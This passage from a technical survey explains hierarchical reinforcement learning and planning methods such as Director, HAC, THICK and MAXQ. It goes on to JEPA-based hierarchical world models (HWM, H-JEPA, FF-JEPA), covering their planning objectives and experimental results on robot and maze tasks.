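Director's manager sets a new goal every 8 steps, but that interval doesn't limit how far ahead it can aim. A goal can be much more than 8 steps away, and Hafner and colleagues found that the manager often picks the most distant one the worker can achieve. In the ant maze, it used more intermediate goals early in training and fewer, more distant ones as the worker improved. The worker can aim that far because it learns a terminal value that covers the time after the 8 steps, calculated as if the goal would stay the same.

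HAC has stricter limits. Levy and colleagues allow only H attempts and also restrict every level's value estimates to between −H and 0. Since each failed attempt adds −1 to the return, the estimates can cover at most H of a level's own steps. But one step at the top level is a whole subgoal, which may take up to 100 primitive steps when there are three levels and H is 10.

In THICK, the interval between upper-level steps varies. *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) splits the lower level's latent state into a part that changes at every step and a small "context" that changes rarely. The context can change only when a gate opens, and training penalises each opening, so the gate opens mainly when something important happens. In one task, the context changed when a robot grasped a door handle.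 In another, it changed when the agent found a key, picked it up, opened a door or left the room.

From any moment, the upper level learns to predict the state and action just before the next change of context, how long it will be until that change, and how much reward the agent will collect in the meantime. Several changes may be possible, such as leaving a room or attacking a monster, so the model learns a code for each.

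THICK's upper level searches over sequences of these codes with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that looks further along the more promising branches. It takes the state predicted for the end of the first jump as the subgoal. The lower level uses the cross-entropy method to search for actions, scoring them by predicted reward plus 0.025 times the similarity between the states they are predicted to lead to and the subgoal. Because this weight is small, the subgoal matters mostly where there is no reward to follow. The upper level plans again only when the context changes.

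A plan of four jumps might therefore cover 20 primitive steps or 2,000. The designer controls this only indirectly, through the penalty on opening the gate, which Gumbsch and colleagues adjusted for different tasks. But THICK predicts how long each jump will take, so adding up those predictions gives an estimate of a plan's length in primitive steps before the agent carries it out, although the estimate is only as reliable as the model.

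As with options, the upper level's objective horizon depends on whether it discounts per decision or per primitive step. HIRO and Director each use a discount of 0.99 at both levels. According to their papers, the upper level sums the rewards between decisions and discounts once per decision.

| System | Lower level's discount | Upper level's discount | Upper level's objective horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
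| FuN, Montezuma's Revenge | 0.99 per step | 0.999 per step | 1,000 steps |
| FuN, other Atari games | 0.95 per step | 0.95 or 0.99 per step | 20 or 100 steps |
| HIRO | 0.99 per step | 0.99 per subgoal | about 1,000 steps |
| Director | 0.99 per step | 0.99 per 8 steps | about 800 steps |

The figure for HIRO assumes a new subgoal every 10 steps, which is how often Nachum and colleagues train the upper level. Their episodes last 500 steps, and the upper level's horizon covers the whole episode. Director simulates only 16 steps, or two of the manager's decisions, and uses terminal values for the rest. THICK discounts each jump by its predicted duration in primitive steps, as the Bellman equation for options does.

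### When every part is optimal but the whole is not

A worker can reach every target it is given and still leave the agent with a poor result. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) distinguishes two standards of optimality for a hierarchy. A hierarchically optimal policy is the best overall policy that the hierarchy allows. In a recursively optimal policy, each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it.

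For example, suppose a robot must fetch a parcel from a loading bay, and the upper level begins with the subtask "leave the room". The north door is 3 steps away and the south door 6. The loading bay is another 20 steps from the north door but only 4 from the south door. The best policy for leaving the room uses the north door, so a recursively optimal robot takes 23 steps, while a hierarchically optimal robot leaves by the south door and takes 10. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) also uses the choice of exit to explain the difference between recursive and hierarchical optimality.

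Dietterich's method, MAXQ, aims only for recursive optimality, because this makes it possible to solve each subtask without knowing what the agent will do next. The robot can learn to leave the room once and use that skill on every errand. MAXQ splits the value of choosing child task a during subtask i into two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a)=V(a,s)+C(i,s,a)$$

V is the expected reward while a runs, and C is the expected reward after a finishes until i is complete. Neither includes reward after i ends, so the robot ignores the long walk from the north door. A designer can fix this by making the destination an input to the subtask, but the agent must then learn how to leave the room for each destination and loses some of the benefit of a reusable skill.

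A precise subgoal removes some of the ambiguity. If the upper level specifies the south door, for example, it has already chosen the exit, but the worker may still arrive facing the wrong way or with a nearly empty battery. HIRO's targets cover the position of every limb, which leaves less unspecified but also makes the worker match details that may not matter. Hafner and colleagues suggest letting the manager specify only the relevant parts of a state.

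Another way to coordinate the levels is to give the worker some of the task's reward, as FuN does. Hafner and colleagues also tried this with Director, and it closed the remaining gap to a strong flat agent on standard benchmarks. However, adding the task's reward extends the worker's objective beyond its current subgoal. If the worker were rewarded only for reaching subgoals, nothing that happened after the last one would affect its return.

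### Whether the lower levels can carry out the plan

In the loading-bay example, both routes worked, but one was longer. An abstract plan can also be impossible to carry out. A city map may show a bridge without showing that it is closed, so a walker who plans from the map may not discover the problem until reaching the bridge.

Researchers in classical planning, where the planner works with exact rules about what each action does, studied this problem long before neural world models. In the early 1990s, Fahiem Bacchus and Qiang Yang described an ideal case, the downward refinement property, in which a planner can fill in the details of every abstract solution to get a working plan without changing the abstract solution. The planner can then settle each level before starting the next. Bacchus and Yang acknowledged that few practical hierarchies have this property, so they also modelled how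 much search is needed when only some abstract plans can be completed. If one in ten can, a planner will try about ten on average, and may need a long lower-level search to establish that a plan fails.

In 2007, Bhaskara Marthi, Stuart Russell and Jason Wolfe published a way to detect some of these failures earlier, called "angelic semantics". It describes a high-level action by the set of all states the agent could reach with it. "Angelic" means that the agent, rather than an opponent, chooses how to carry out the action. The exact set is usually too complicated to compute, so the planner uses two approximations. The optimistic set contains every state the agent can reach and possibly some it can't. The pessimistic set contains only states the agent can reach, but may leave some out.

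Suppose a lower level has ten steps to reach a target on a grid. The optimistic set could contain every cell within ten steps, ignoring walls, and the pessimistic set only the cells along corridors the robot can definitely follow. The planner can reject a target 12 cells away because it is outside the optimistic set. It can accept a target in one of those corridors before working out the individual steps. If the target is 8 cells away behind a wall, the planner has to work out the steps to find out whether the robot can reach it. The planner can test a whole plan the same way, using the set of states reachable after one action as the starting point for the next.

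If the description of the high-level action is correct, the lower levels also can't leave the optimistic set, however they carry out the action.

Learned subgoal systems have no such guarantee, but HAC includes a rough check. Its rewritten experience treats the lower levels as if they always succeeded, so Levy and colleagues test about 30% of subgoals by running the lower levels without exploratory noise. If the agent misses the subgoal, the upper level gets a penalty of −H. Without these tests, the upper levels always learned to set impossible subgoals and gave them high values, probably because nothing in their experience showed that the subgoals were out of reach. Penalising every miss, including those caused by random exploration, didn't work well either, probably because it led the upper levels to choose targets that were too close.

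HIQL can make a different mistake because it learns values from sequences of states, without the actions. If the wind sometimes blew a door open in the recordings, HIQL can't distinguish this from an agent opening the door. Park and colleagues warn that in an environment with chance events, the method will generally overestimate values because it treats luck as something the agent controls. The upper level might then choose a subgoal behind a door that the worker can't open.

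## Hierarchical joint-embedding predictive architectures

In most of the subgoal systems above, a trained network outputs the subgoal directly. In a hierarchical joint-embedding predictive architecture, each level searches with a world model, as a flat planner does, and the upper level's predicted states become subgoals for the level below. Because the agent searches at run time, it can work towards a goal image that never appeared in training.

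### Predicting an encoding instead of a picture

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, is a model that encodes two observations and learns to predict one encoding from the other. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, made it the centrepiece of a design for autonomous agents. One encoder turns an observation x into a vector s_x, another turns a later observation y into s_y, and a predictor estimates s_y from s_x. LeCun calls the prediction error the energy:

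$$E(x,y)=D\left(s_y,\;\mathrm{Pred}(s_x)\right)$$

Here D measures the distance between two vectors. A well-trained JEPA assigns low energy to any y that could plausibly follow x and higher energy to all other y.

A model that predicted y itself would have to get every pixel right. LeCun's example is a video of a car approaching a fork in the road. The encoders can keep the car's position, direction and speed while dropping the trees beside the road. Whether the car goes left or right still matters, but x may not contain enough information to determine it. The predictor can therefore take an extra input for the missing information, here 0 for left and 1 for right. In a world model used for planning, the predictor also takes the agent's action. V-JEPA 2, which controlled the robot arm in the first section, is a JEPA of this kind.

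Training a JEPA on prediction error alone can lead to collapse, where the encoders output the same vector for every observation. The predictor is then always right, but the latent state contains no information. Another form of collapse occurs when the predictor ignores s_x and copies the answer from the extra input. LeCun therefore wants training to maximize the information in both encodings, make s_y easy to predict from s_x, and minimize the information in the extra input.

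One way to prevent collapse is to train the model to give a high energy to mismatched pairs of x and y. LeCun argues against this because the number of pairs needed may grow exponentially with the size of the encoding. He prefers to add a term to the training loss that directly penalises uninformative encodings.

### LeCun's proposal

LeCun's agent uses receding-horizon planning to find the actions whose predicted states have the lowest total cost. Part of the cost is fixed and part is learned. The cost of a state s is

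$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which the designer builds in and later training doesn't change. A robot's IC terms might be high when something presses on it too hard, when it is near extreme heat, or when its battery is low. LeCun also suggests terms that make human company rewarding or encourage curiosity. He argues that the intrinsic cost must stay fixed to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. The TC terms make up the critic, which the agent trains to predict future intrinsic costs.

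However, a module called the configurator sets the weights u and v, and can change them so that the agent concentrates on different subgoals at different times. If it set a fixed term's weight to zero, that term would no longer affect the plan. The protection that fixed terms offer therefore also depends on what controls their weights.

The critic serves as a terminal value. In the simplest version, the agent stores each state with its intrinsic cost and trains the critic to predict the intrinsic cost a fixed time after a given state. LeCun mentions discounted future costs as a more complex alternative. He describes the agent's ultimate goal as minimising intrinsic cost over the long run, so its objective horizon can be much longer than the period it simulates.

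For long-range planning, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs into an architecture he calls H-JEPA. The upper JEPA takes the lower one's encodings as input and predicts further ahead in less detail. To plan, the upper level first searches for abstract actions that lead to a low-cost state, and the lower level then searches for actions that meet the resulting targets. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (Dawid and LeCun, 2023) describes H-JEPA as the building block of the whole proposal.

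The 2022 document is a position paper. Two 2026 systems, both with LeCun as a co-author, implement its hierarchical planning. They omit the intrinsic cost and the critic, and score a plan by how close it comes to a goal image. They also omit the extra input that represents uncertain outcomes, such as which way the car will turn, so each level predicts a single future for each plan.

### HWM: two predictors in one latent space

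*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) introduces HWM, which adds an upper level to an existing flat world model. The researchers tried it with three such models, including the one from V-JEPA 2. Both levels share an encoder and therefore a latent space. The lower-level predictor, F⁽¹⁾, takes a latent state and a primitive action and predicts the next state. The upper-level predictor, F⁽²⁾, takes a macro-action in place of the primitive action and predicts a state further ahead.

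A macro-action is a short learned code that stands for a chunk of lower-level actions. To train the upper level, the researchers pick a few moments from a recording, which they call waypoints. An action encoder compresses all the actions between one waypoint and the next into a code. From the states and codes so far, F⁽²⁾ then predicts the latent state at the next waypoint. The loss for a stretch of recording with N waypoints is

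$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left\lVert \hat z_{t_{k+1}}-z_{t_{k+1}}\right\rVert_1$$

where t_k is the time of the k-th waypoint, z is the encoded state, ẑ is the prediction, and the double bars with the subscript 1 stand for the sum of absolute differences. The same loss trains the action encoder, which thus learns to keep whatever helps predict where the actions lead.

For the robot arm, each code has only four numbers, while a single primitive action has seven. The short code reduces the computation needed for the search, and it also favoured subgoals that the arm could approach directly. With longer codes, the upper level usually found valid plans, but some of their subgoals required the arm to move away from the target first, which the lower level does poorly.

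To plan, the upper level looks for H macro-actions, l₁ to l_H, that end near the goal. The lower level looks for h primitive actions, a₁ to a_h, that end near the first state the upper level predicts:

$$\min_{l_1,\dots,l_H}\left\lVert z_g-F^{(2)}(l_1,\dots,l_H;\,z_1)\right\rVert_1,\qquad \min_{a_1,\dots,a_h}\left\lVert \tilde z_1-F^{(1)}(a_1,\dots,a_h;\,z_1)\right\rVert_1$$

Here z₁ is the current latent state, z_g the encoded goal picture, and z̃₁ the state the upper level predicts after its first macro-action. Each F stands for a whole rollout, and the planner compares only the rollout's last state with the target. Because the levels share a latent space, the lower level can compare its predictions with the subgoal directly. For the robot arm, the planner chooses two macro-actions at the upper level and two primitive actions at the lower level, executes one primitive action, and plans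 again at both levels.

For the robot arm, the researchers chose the middle waypoint of each recording at random, so the chunks vary in length. The code is the predictor's only source of information about how long a chunk lasts. A plan of two macro-actions therefore has no set duration, and its reach depends on which codes the search selects. But in HWM's simulated maze, every chunk covers ten time steps, so the planning depth determines the reach.

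### H-JEPA: a latent space for each level

When levels share a latent space, the upper level has to predict everything the lower level represents, even details that are unpredictable over a long jump. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, October 2026) gives each level its own encoder and latent space. The name comes from LeCun's proposal, but from here on "H-JEPA" means the 2026 system.

Level 1 is LeWM, a flat JEPA world model released earlier in 2026, which encodes a camera image as a latent state z⁽¹⁾. Each higher level has an encoder that turns the latent state of the level below into its own, so the level-2 encoder, E⁽²⁾, turns z⁽¹⁾ into z⁽²⁾. One step at a higher level covers s steps of the level below, where s is the higher level's stride. In the simulated tasks, a level-1 step covers 5 primitive steps and every stride is 2, so steps at levels 2, 3 and 4 cover 10, 20 and 40 primitive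 steps.

Each upper level also has an action encoder, which compresses two actions from the level below into one macro-action of four numbers. In Visual AntMaze, another maze for the simulated ant, the agent sets eight joint torques at every primitive step, so level 3 represents the 160 torques of twenty primitive steps with four numbers.

The prediction loss at level ℓ is

$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}_{\text{pred}}=\frac{1}{c_\ell}\sum_{\tau=1}^{c_\ell}\left\lVert F^{(\ell)}\!\left(z^{(\ell)}_{\le\tau},\,a^{(\ell)}_{\le\tau}\right)-z^{(\ell)}_{\tau+1}\right\rVert_2^2$$

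The level's predictor, F⁽ℓ⁾, receives the latent states and actions up to time τ, counted in the level's own steps, and predicts the latent state at τ + 1. The double bars with the subscript and superscript 2 stand for the sum of squared differences. The loss averages over c_ℓ predictions, where c_ℓ is three in the simulated tasks. Every prediction starts from encoded observations, so errors don't accumulate during training as they do in a rollout.

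Zhang and colleagues prevent collapse with a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}=\mathcal{L}^{(\ell)}_{\text{pred}}+\lambda_\ell\,\mathrm{SIGReg}\!\left(Z^{(\ell)}\right)$$

Z⁽ℓ⁾ is a batch of the level's latent states, and λ_ℓ is the term's weight. SIGReg penalizes batches that are not normally distributed. It projects every latent state onto 1,024 random directions and measures how far the projections along each direction depart from a standard normal distribution. If an encoder gave the same output for every image, all the projections along each direction would be equal, and the penalty would be high.

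The researchers train all levels together on the sum of their losses. Errors at an upper level therefore also adjust the encoders below it, and each level learns to keep what it can predict over its own steps. In the maze task, the ant's legs swing many times while its body crosses the maze. Higher levels lose much of the information about leg pose but still represent the ant's position accurately. In tasks such as Push-T, where everything changes at a similar speed, level 2 keeps about the same information as level 1.

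This loss of detail would complicate the use of LeCun's fixed costs. A cost term for strain in the legs, for instance, would be hard to compute at a level whose states barely describe the legs. The designer would need to apply it at a lower level, which predicts less far ahead.

SIGReg was not enough on DROID, a collection of real robot videos in which the room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next. The room is easy to predict because it stays the same throughout a recording, so the encoder represented the room and left out the robot. The latent states still differed between recordings, so they could satisfy SIGReg. Zhang and colleagues added a third loss term, which trains a separate network to infer the action taken between two successive latent states. The network can't do this if the latent states leave out the robot.

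Adding levels also requires longer recordings. One training sample requires at least 16 consecutive primitive steps with one level, 31 with two, 61 with three and 121 with four. Push-T recordings average 125 steps, so many are too short to train a fourth level. With a fixed stride, the length of the available recordings limits how long the top level's steps can be.

### The planning objectives

The top level, L, searches for the sequence of macro-actions whose last predicted state is closest to the goal:

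$$a^{(L),*}_{0},\dots,a^{(L),*}_{H_L-1}=\arg\min_{a^{(L)}_0,\dots,a^{(L)}_{H_L-1}}\left\lVert \hat z^{(L)}_{H_L}-g^{(L)}\right\rVert_2^2$$

H_L is the top level's planning depth, and ẑ⁽ᴸ⁾ with subscript H_L is the state it predicts after that many steps. g⁽ᴸ⁾ is the goal picture encoded at the top level. "Arg min" means the choice that minimizes the distance, and an asterisk marks the result of the search.

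If the goal lies beyond the plan's reach, this distance also serves as a rough terminal value, because it roughly indicates how far is left to go. How good the estimate is depends on the latent space. In the ant maze, level-1 distances are almost constant except near the goal, while distances at higher levels rise steadily along the corridors.

Each lower level, ℓ, tries to match states from the best plan of the level above:

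$$\min_{a^{(\ell)}_0,\dots,a^{(\ell)}_{H_\ell-1}}\left[\left\lVert \tilde z^{(\ell+1)}_{K}-\hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_{K}\right\rVert_2^2+\beta\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\left\lVert \tilde z^{(\ell+1)}_{i}-\hat z^{(\ell+1),*}_{i}\right\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The states with a hat and an asterisk are the subgoals, and K is the number of them that the lower level has to match. A tilde marks the lower level's own prediction for the same moment, after the upper level's encoder has translated it into the upper latent space:

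$$\tilde z^{(\ell+1)}_{i}=E^{(\ell+1)}\!\left(\hat z^{(\ell)}_{i\,s_{\ell+1}}\right)$$

With a stride of 2, for example, subgoal 1 corresponds to the lower level's second predicted state. The weight β determines how much the intermediate subgoals count compared with the last one.

When the agent replans as it goes, K is 1, so the sum disappears and the lower level plans only toward the first subgoal, which requires a planning depth of 2. The DROID videos can't respond to a planner's actions, so the system makes one plan for the whole clip of about seven seconds. Level 1 plans 36 steps to match all 12 of level 2's predicted states, with β set to 0.5.

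Because the comparison takes place in the upper latent space, the lower level can reach any of the states that are similar in that space. The ant can arrive in almost any pose as long as its body is in the right place, whereas HIRO's subgoals specify the position of every limb. For the two simulated manipulation tasks, Zhang and colleagues limited this freedom with a small penalty on level-1 plans whose actions, once compressed, differ from the macro-action that level 2 chose.

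### One planning cycle in the ant maze

In these tests, the ant has to reach the place shown in a goal picture, which takes an expert 82 primitive steps on average. The run budget is 350. The three-level planner starts an episode with these settings:

| | Step length | Planning depth | Reach | Candidate plans | Numbers in each plan | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 20 | 5 | 100 | 400 | 20 | the goal picture |
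| Level 2 | 10 | 2 | 20 | 100 | 8 | level 3's first predicted state |
| Level 1 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 80 | level 2's first predicted state |

Step length and reach are measured in primitive steps. Each lower level's reach equals the length of one step at the level above, so its plan ends at the moment the subgoal describes.

At the start of a cycle, the level-1 encoder combines the camera image with readings of the ant's joints and movement, and the encoders of levels 2 and 3 convert the result into their own latent states. The encoders process the goal in the same way.

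Level 3 starts with 400 candidate plans of five macro-actions each. It simulates every plan with its own predictor and measures how far the fifth predicted state is from the goal. Because the predictor is a neural network, the planner can calculate how a small change to any number in the plan would change that distance. It uses these calculations to improve all the candidates through a form of gradient descent for up to 90 rounds, then selects the best one. It passes down only the first of the five predicted states, which describes where the ant should be in 20 primitive steps.

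Level 2 then searches for two macro-actions that lead to that state. It simulates them in its own latent space, translates the second predicted state with level 3's encoder, and compares the result with the subgoal. It passes down the state that its best plan is predicted to reach after 10 primitive steps.

Level 1 searches in the same way, but its plan consists of two blocks of joint torques, each covering five primitive steps. Level 2's encoder translates level 1's predictions for the comparison. In practice, level 1's score includes both of its predicted states, although the objective above uses only the last. The ant carries out all ten primitive steps and receives a new camera image, and then all three levels plan again from scratch. An episode has at most 35 such cycles.

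The planner follows only the first tenth of each level 3 plan before discarding the rest. The long plan serves to choose the next subgoal. A flat LeWM planner on the same task plans 23 steps of five primitive steps each, so every candidate plan contains 920 torques, whereas the three levels of H-JEPA search over 20, 8 and 80 numbers.

### Shrinking depth and clipped macro-actions

The top-level objective depends only on the last predicted state, so reaching the goal early does not improve a plan's score. If the depth stayed at five, level 3 would keep searching for plans that end at the goal 100 primitive steps later, even when the ant was right in front of the goal. Each new plan could delay the arrival again.

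Both systems therefore reduce the top level's depth as an episode goes on. In HWM, the depth after t lower-level steps is

$$H_t=\max\left(H_{\min},\;H-\lfloor t/h\rfloor\right)$$

where H is the initial depth, h the lower level's depth, and H_min the smallest depth allowed. The brackets mean rounding down. On the hardest Push-T setting, H and h are both 5, and a lower-level step covers five primitive steps. The upper level's depth therefore falls by one every 25 primitive steps. It reaches 1 when 25 of the 125 steps in the run budget remain.

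In H-JEPA's ant maze, level 3's depth falls from five to one over the episode, so its reach shrinks from 100 primitive steps to 80, 60 and 40. When its depth reaches one, the planner skips level 3, and level 2 plans directly towards the final goal. Level 1 later takes over from level 2 with a depth of up to four, which also shrinks. The lower levels still measure distance to the goal in level 3's latent space.

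These schedules depend on elapsed time, whether or not the agent has made progress, and the depth resets to its full value when the next episode starts.

The upper-level search also needs limits on the macro-actions. The environment restricts each joint torque to between −1 and 1, but a macro-action belongs to a learned space with no natural boundaries. An unrestricted search could choose a code that no real sequence of actions would produce. Because the predictor was not trained on such codes, it might predict anything, including a jump straight to the goal.

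To prevent this, H-JEPA stores the last 4,000 macro-actions from training at each upper level and draws its starting candidates from a normal distribution fitted to them. After each search round, it clips each number in a macro-action to between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the stored values. HWM does nearly the same with 4,096 stored macro-actions.

Clipping limits each number separately, so the planner can still choose a combination of values that never occurred together in training. HWM's training chunks for the robot arm come from segments of at most four seconds, so clipping also affects reach indirectly by making it harder for the planner to find a code for a much longer movement. It does not limit how many macro-actions a plan can contain.

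### An upper level that doesn't search

*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, June 2026) keeps the lower level's search but replaces the upper level's with a single prediction. The upper level, called a latent planner, uses the current latent state to predict the state that should come 25 primitive steps later. It has no macro-actions and receives no goal picture. The lower level, again LeWM, uses the cross-entropy method to find actions that lead to the predicted state. After 25 steps, the latent planner predicts the next subgoal.

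The researchers trained the latent planner on successful demonstrations of Push-T. They encoded each demonstration with LeWM's frozen encoder and kept one state in every 25. One version of the planner predicts the next subgoal state from up to three past ones, and is trained to minimise the squared distance between its prediction and the actual next subgoal state.

The other version is a diffusion model, which takes only the current state as input and generates the next three subgoals together. In training, the researchers add random noise to the true subgoals, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a prediction, the network starts from noise and removes it in stages. The agent uses only the first of the three subgoals before predicting again.

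Both versions of the latent planner can learn from demonstration videos without action labels, provided that a world model for the lower level already exists. For each 25-step cycle, the simpler version takes about 2 milliseconds to plan and the diffusion version about 243, compared with 927 for the lower level's search.

In LeCun's proposal, an agent that has planned a task can similarly train a policy to reproduce the actions it found, then perform the task without planning. FF-JEPA's upper level learns from demonstrations instead, so it has no objective that a user could change at run time. A user can give HWM and H-JEPA a new goal by supplying a new picture, but FF-JEPA would need demonstrations of the new task.

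The latent planner can't check whether the lower level is able to reach a subgoal. Masip and colleagues describe runs in which the subgoal looked correct but the agent drifted away. They suspect this happens when the agent is too far from the position shown in the subgoal. In other runs, the latent planner produced a state that didn't include the agent.

In the simpler version of FF-JEPA, the upper level has a planning depth of 1 and a reach of 25 primitive steps. The agent can still complete tasks that take 75 steps or more, because each subgoal continues a course that ended in success in the demonstrations. The upper level never simulates that ending, so reducing its planning depth would not stop the agent from acting towards long-range goals.

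## What experiments show about hierarchical planning

HWM adds an upper level to an existing flat planner and keeps the same kind of lower level, so comparing the two planners directly tests the effect of hierarchy. Its developers made this comparison on a real robot arm and in two simulated tasks.

### A robot arm with one goal picture

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* compares its hierarchical planner, HWM, with V-JEPA 2's flat planner. Both use the same lower-level design and were trained on the same roughly 130 hours of robot video. Each planner received one picture of the finished task and the arm's final pose. With HWM, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 35 of 50 trials (70%), and a box in 30 of 50 (60%). With the flat planner, it failed all 100 trials. Of seven drawer tasks, HWM solved five, and the flat planner solved the two that need only a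 straight push or pull.

The 50 trials with each object were five attempts at each of 10 arrangements, and repeated attempts at the same arrangement nearly always ended the same way, so these percentages rest on fewer than 50 independent cases. With the cup, HWM succeeded at least four times out of five in seven arrangements and at most once in the other three. The 95% confidence interval of 55% to 82% treats every attempt as independent, so it understates how much the success rate might change with new arrangements.

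The hand-made grasp pictures raised both the flat planner and HWM to 80% success, so the flat planner did just as well without an upper level when it had a good subgoal. HWM's advantage on these tasks is that it finds a usable subgoal by itself, although with its own subgoals it scored 10 percentage points lower on the cup and 20 lower on the box than with the hand-made ones. Its failures were mostly near misses and errors in judging depth, perhaps because coarse subgoals omit details that the lower level needs.

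The researchers also tested π₀.₅-DROID, a robot policy that takes instructions in words. It succeeded in 68% of trials with the cup and 36% with the box. This comparison is less direct because the policy had an extra wrist camera and needed a plate to mark the destination.

### Longer tasks in simulation

In simulation, the advantage of hierarchical planning grows with the distance to the goal. For Push-T, this distance is the number of steps between the start and the goal in an expert's recording. For the maze, it is the length of the shortest path, in grid cells.

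| Task | Distance | Flat planner | HWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| Maze | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| Maze | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| Maze | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

HWM also succeeded as often or more often with up to three times less computation per plan. A larger flat model still did worse. On Push-T at 75 steps, a flat model with 98 million parameters succeeded in 15% of trials, while HWM, with 94 million, succeeded in 61%.

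The gain on the hardest mazes is less certain than the table suggests, because the paper reports different figures elsewhere. At this distance, the flat maze planner scores 44% in the table but 63% in the paper's comparison of model sizes. HWM with its usual ten-step chunks scores 83% in the table but 77% in a separate test of chunk lengths. Hierarchy added between 14 and 39 points, depending on which figures one compares.

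The benefit of a second level depends on how actions are encoded and how long each chunk is. When the researchers replaced the short macro-action codes with the full list of primitive actions, success on the hardest mazes fell to 37%, below either figure for the flat planner. The upper level then made fewer predictions than a flat planner but still had a very large space of plans to search. Success was 50% with six-step chunks and between 75% and 78% with chunks of 10 to 14 steps. Length also mattered on robot video, where a single long jump helped only beyond 1 to 1.5 seconds.

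The measured advantage of hierarchical planning also depends on the flat planner used for comparison, and looks larger when that planner is weaker. At 75 steps on Push-T, flat planners succeeded in 17% of trials in the HWM tests, 40% in the H-JEPA tests and 3.5% in the FF-JEPA tests. These figures can't be used to rank the planners, because the tests used different world models, search methods and run budgets.

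The diffusion version of FF-JEPA reached a 92% success rate. From random starting positions, where the flat planner never succeeded, it reached 82%, and 76% when Masip and colleagues trained its upper level on 200 demonstrations instead of 8,318. Its 92% is not directly comparable with HWM's 61%, because the two were tested under different conditions. FF-JEPA has 150 steps to move the block, always to the same target, which it has seen in training. HWM has 125 steps and can receive any position as its goal.

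### Adding a third and a fourth level

Zhang and colleagues tested H-JEPA with up to four levels in four simulated environments. Besides the ant maze and Push-T, they used Four Rooms, where a dot travels between rooms while a second dot moves as a distraction, and Cube, where a robot arm picks up and places a cube. Each result below is an average over three trained models, with 50 test tasks per model.

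| | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels | 4 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant maze | 18% | 39% | 73% | 63% |
| Four Rooms | 41% | 81% | 96% | 80% |
| Cube | 32% | 47% | 60% | 55% |
| Push-T | 40% | 45% | 17% | 1% |

The drop in the ant maze from three levels to four may be due to chance, since the standard error of the four-level figure is almost 8 points. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WARP-JEPA*, retrained these models with the official settings and found no such drop, measuring 45%, 59% and 62% in the ant maze for two, three and four levels.

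The improvement on Cube from two levels to three can't come from planning at level 3. The tasks last only 20 steps, about the length of one level-3 step, so the planner skips that level and plans toward the goal at level 2. Training with the extra level may have improved the lower ones. The larger search at level 2 may also have helped, since the three-level planner tried 800 candidate plans there and the two-level planner tried 100.

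On Push-T, results got much worse beyond two levels. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, which yield 58% as many training clips for a three-level model as for a flat one, and 14% as many for a four-level model. Li and colleagues attribute it to the length of a level-4 step, which covers 40 primitive steps, or half of an 80-step episode. They consider this too coarse for a task where the agent keeps making contact with the block.

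One of Zhang and colleagues' results favours the first explanation. When they planned with only level 1 of the four-level model, which makes no 40-step predictions, success was still about 1%, compared with 37% for level 1 of the two-level model. However, all levels train together, so training a level with overly long steps might have damaged level 1. Separate latent spaces don't seem to be the cause, since a version with one shared latent space also got worse on Push-T when it had three levels.

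The type of recording used for training also affects how often planning succeeds. In another ant-maze test, Zhang and colleagues compared recordings of random exploration with recordings of an ant walking short, purposeful routes. With exploration alone, two-level models succeeded in 11% of trials and a flat model in 18%. Training level 1 on exploration and level 2 on purposeful routes worked best, with 67% success. Swapping the two gave 2%. The researchers conclude that level 1 benefits from varied movements, while level 2 needs behaviour that stays coherent over its longer steps.

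### Two sources of gain

H-JEPA differs from a flat planner in two main ways. It gives the lower levels nearer targets, and it measures the distance to the goal in a more abstract latent space. To isolate the effect of the second change, Zhang and colleagues planned with level 1 alone and varied only the space in which they measured distance. Level 1 predicted the result of each plan, and the upper levels' encoders mapped both the prediction and the goal into a more abstract space, where the planner compared them. The upper levels did not plan or set subgoals.

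In the ant maze, H-JEPA's full three-level planner succeeded in 73% of trials. The same model succeeded in 22% when the planner measured distance at level 3, and a separately trained flat model succeeded in 18%. The opposite test used a three-level version of HWM, with several step lengths but one shared latent space. H-JEPA's success rate was nearly twice as high, which implies roughly 40% for the HWM version.

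The abstract distance alone added about 4 points, nearer targets alone added about 20, and the two together added 55. The two changes probably depend on each other. The top level needs a reliable measure of distance to choose a good subgoal, while level 1 can't make much use of that measure if the goal is too far away to plan for.

The other environments don't all follow this pattern. In Four Rooms, the version with a shared latent space did about as well as H-JEPA, so the abstract spaces added little to the full planner. They helped the level-1 planner more, raising its success from 43% to 71% in the three-level model. Some of this gain may only undo damage from joint training. In the two-level model, level 1 reached 9% with its own distances, compared with 41% for a flat model trained alone. Using level-2 distances raised it to 39%. On Cube, level-2 distances lowered the two-level model's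 level-1 success from 24% to 13%, and on Push-T they made almost no difference.

In all four environments, the distance to H-JEPA's next subgoal fell more steadily along an expert's path than the distance to the final goal. Zhang and colleagues scored this on a scale where 1 means that the distance never rose and 0 means that it had no overall trend. Distances to the final goal at level 1 scored between 0.48 and 0.75, while distances to the next subgoal scored between 0.89 and 1. A search that follows a steadily falling distance is less likely to get stuck, but these scores describe the expert's path rather than paths the planner chose.

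### What the upper levels keep

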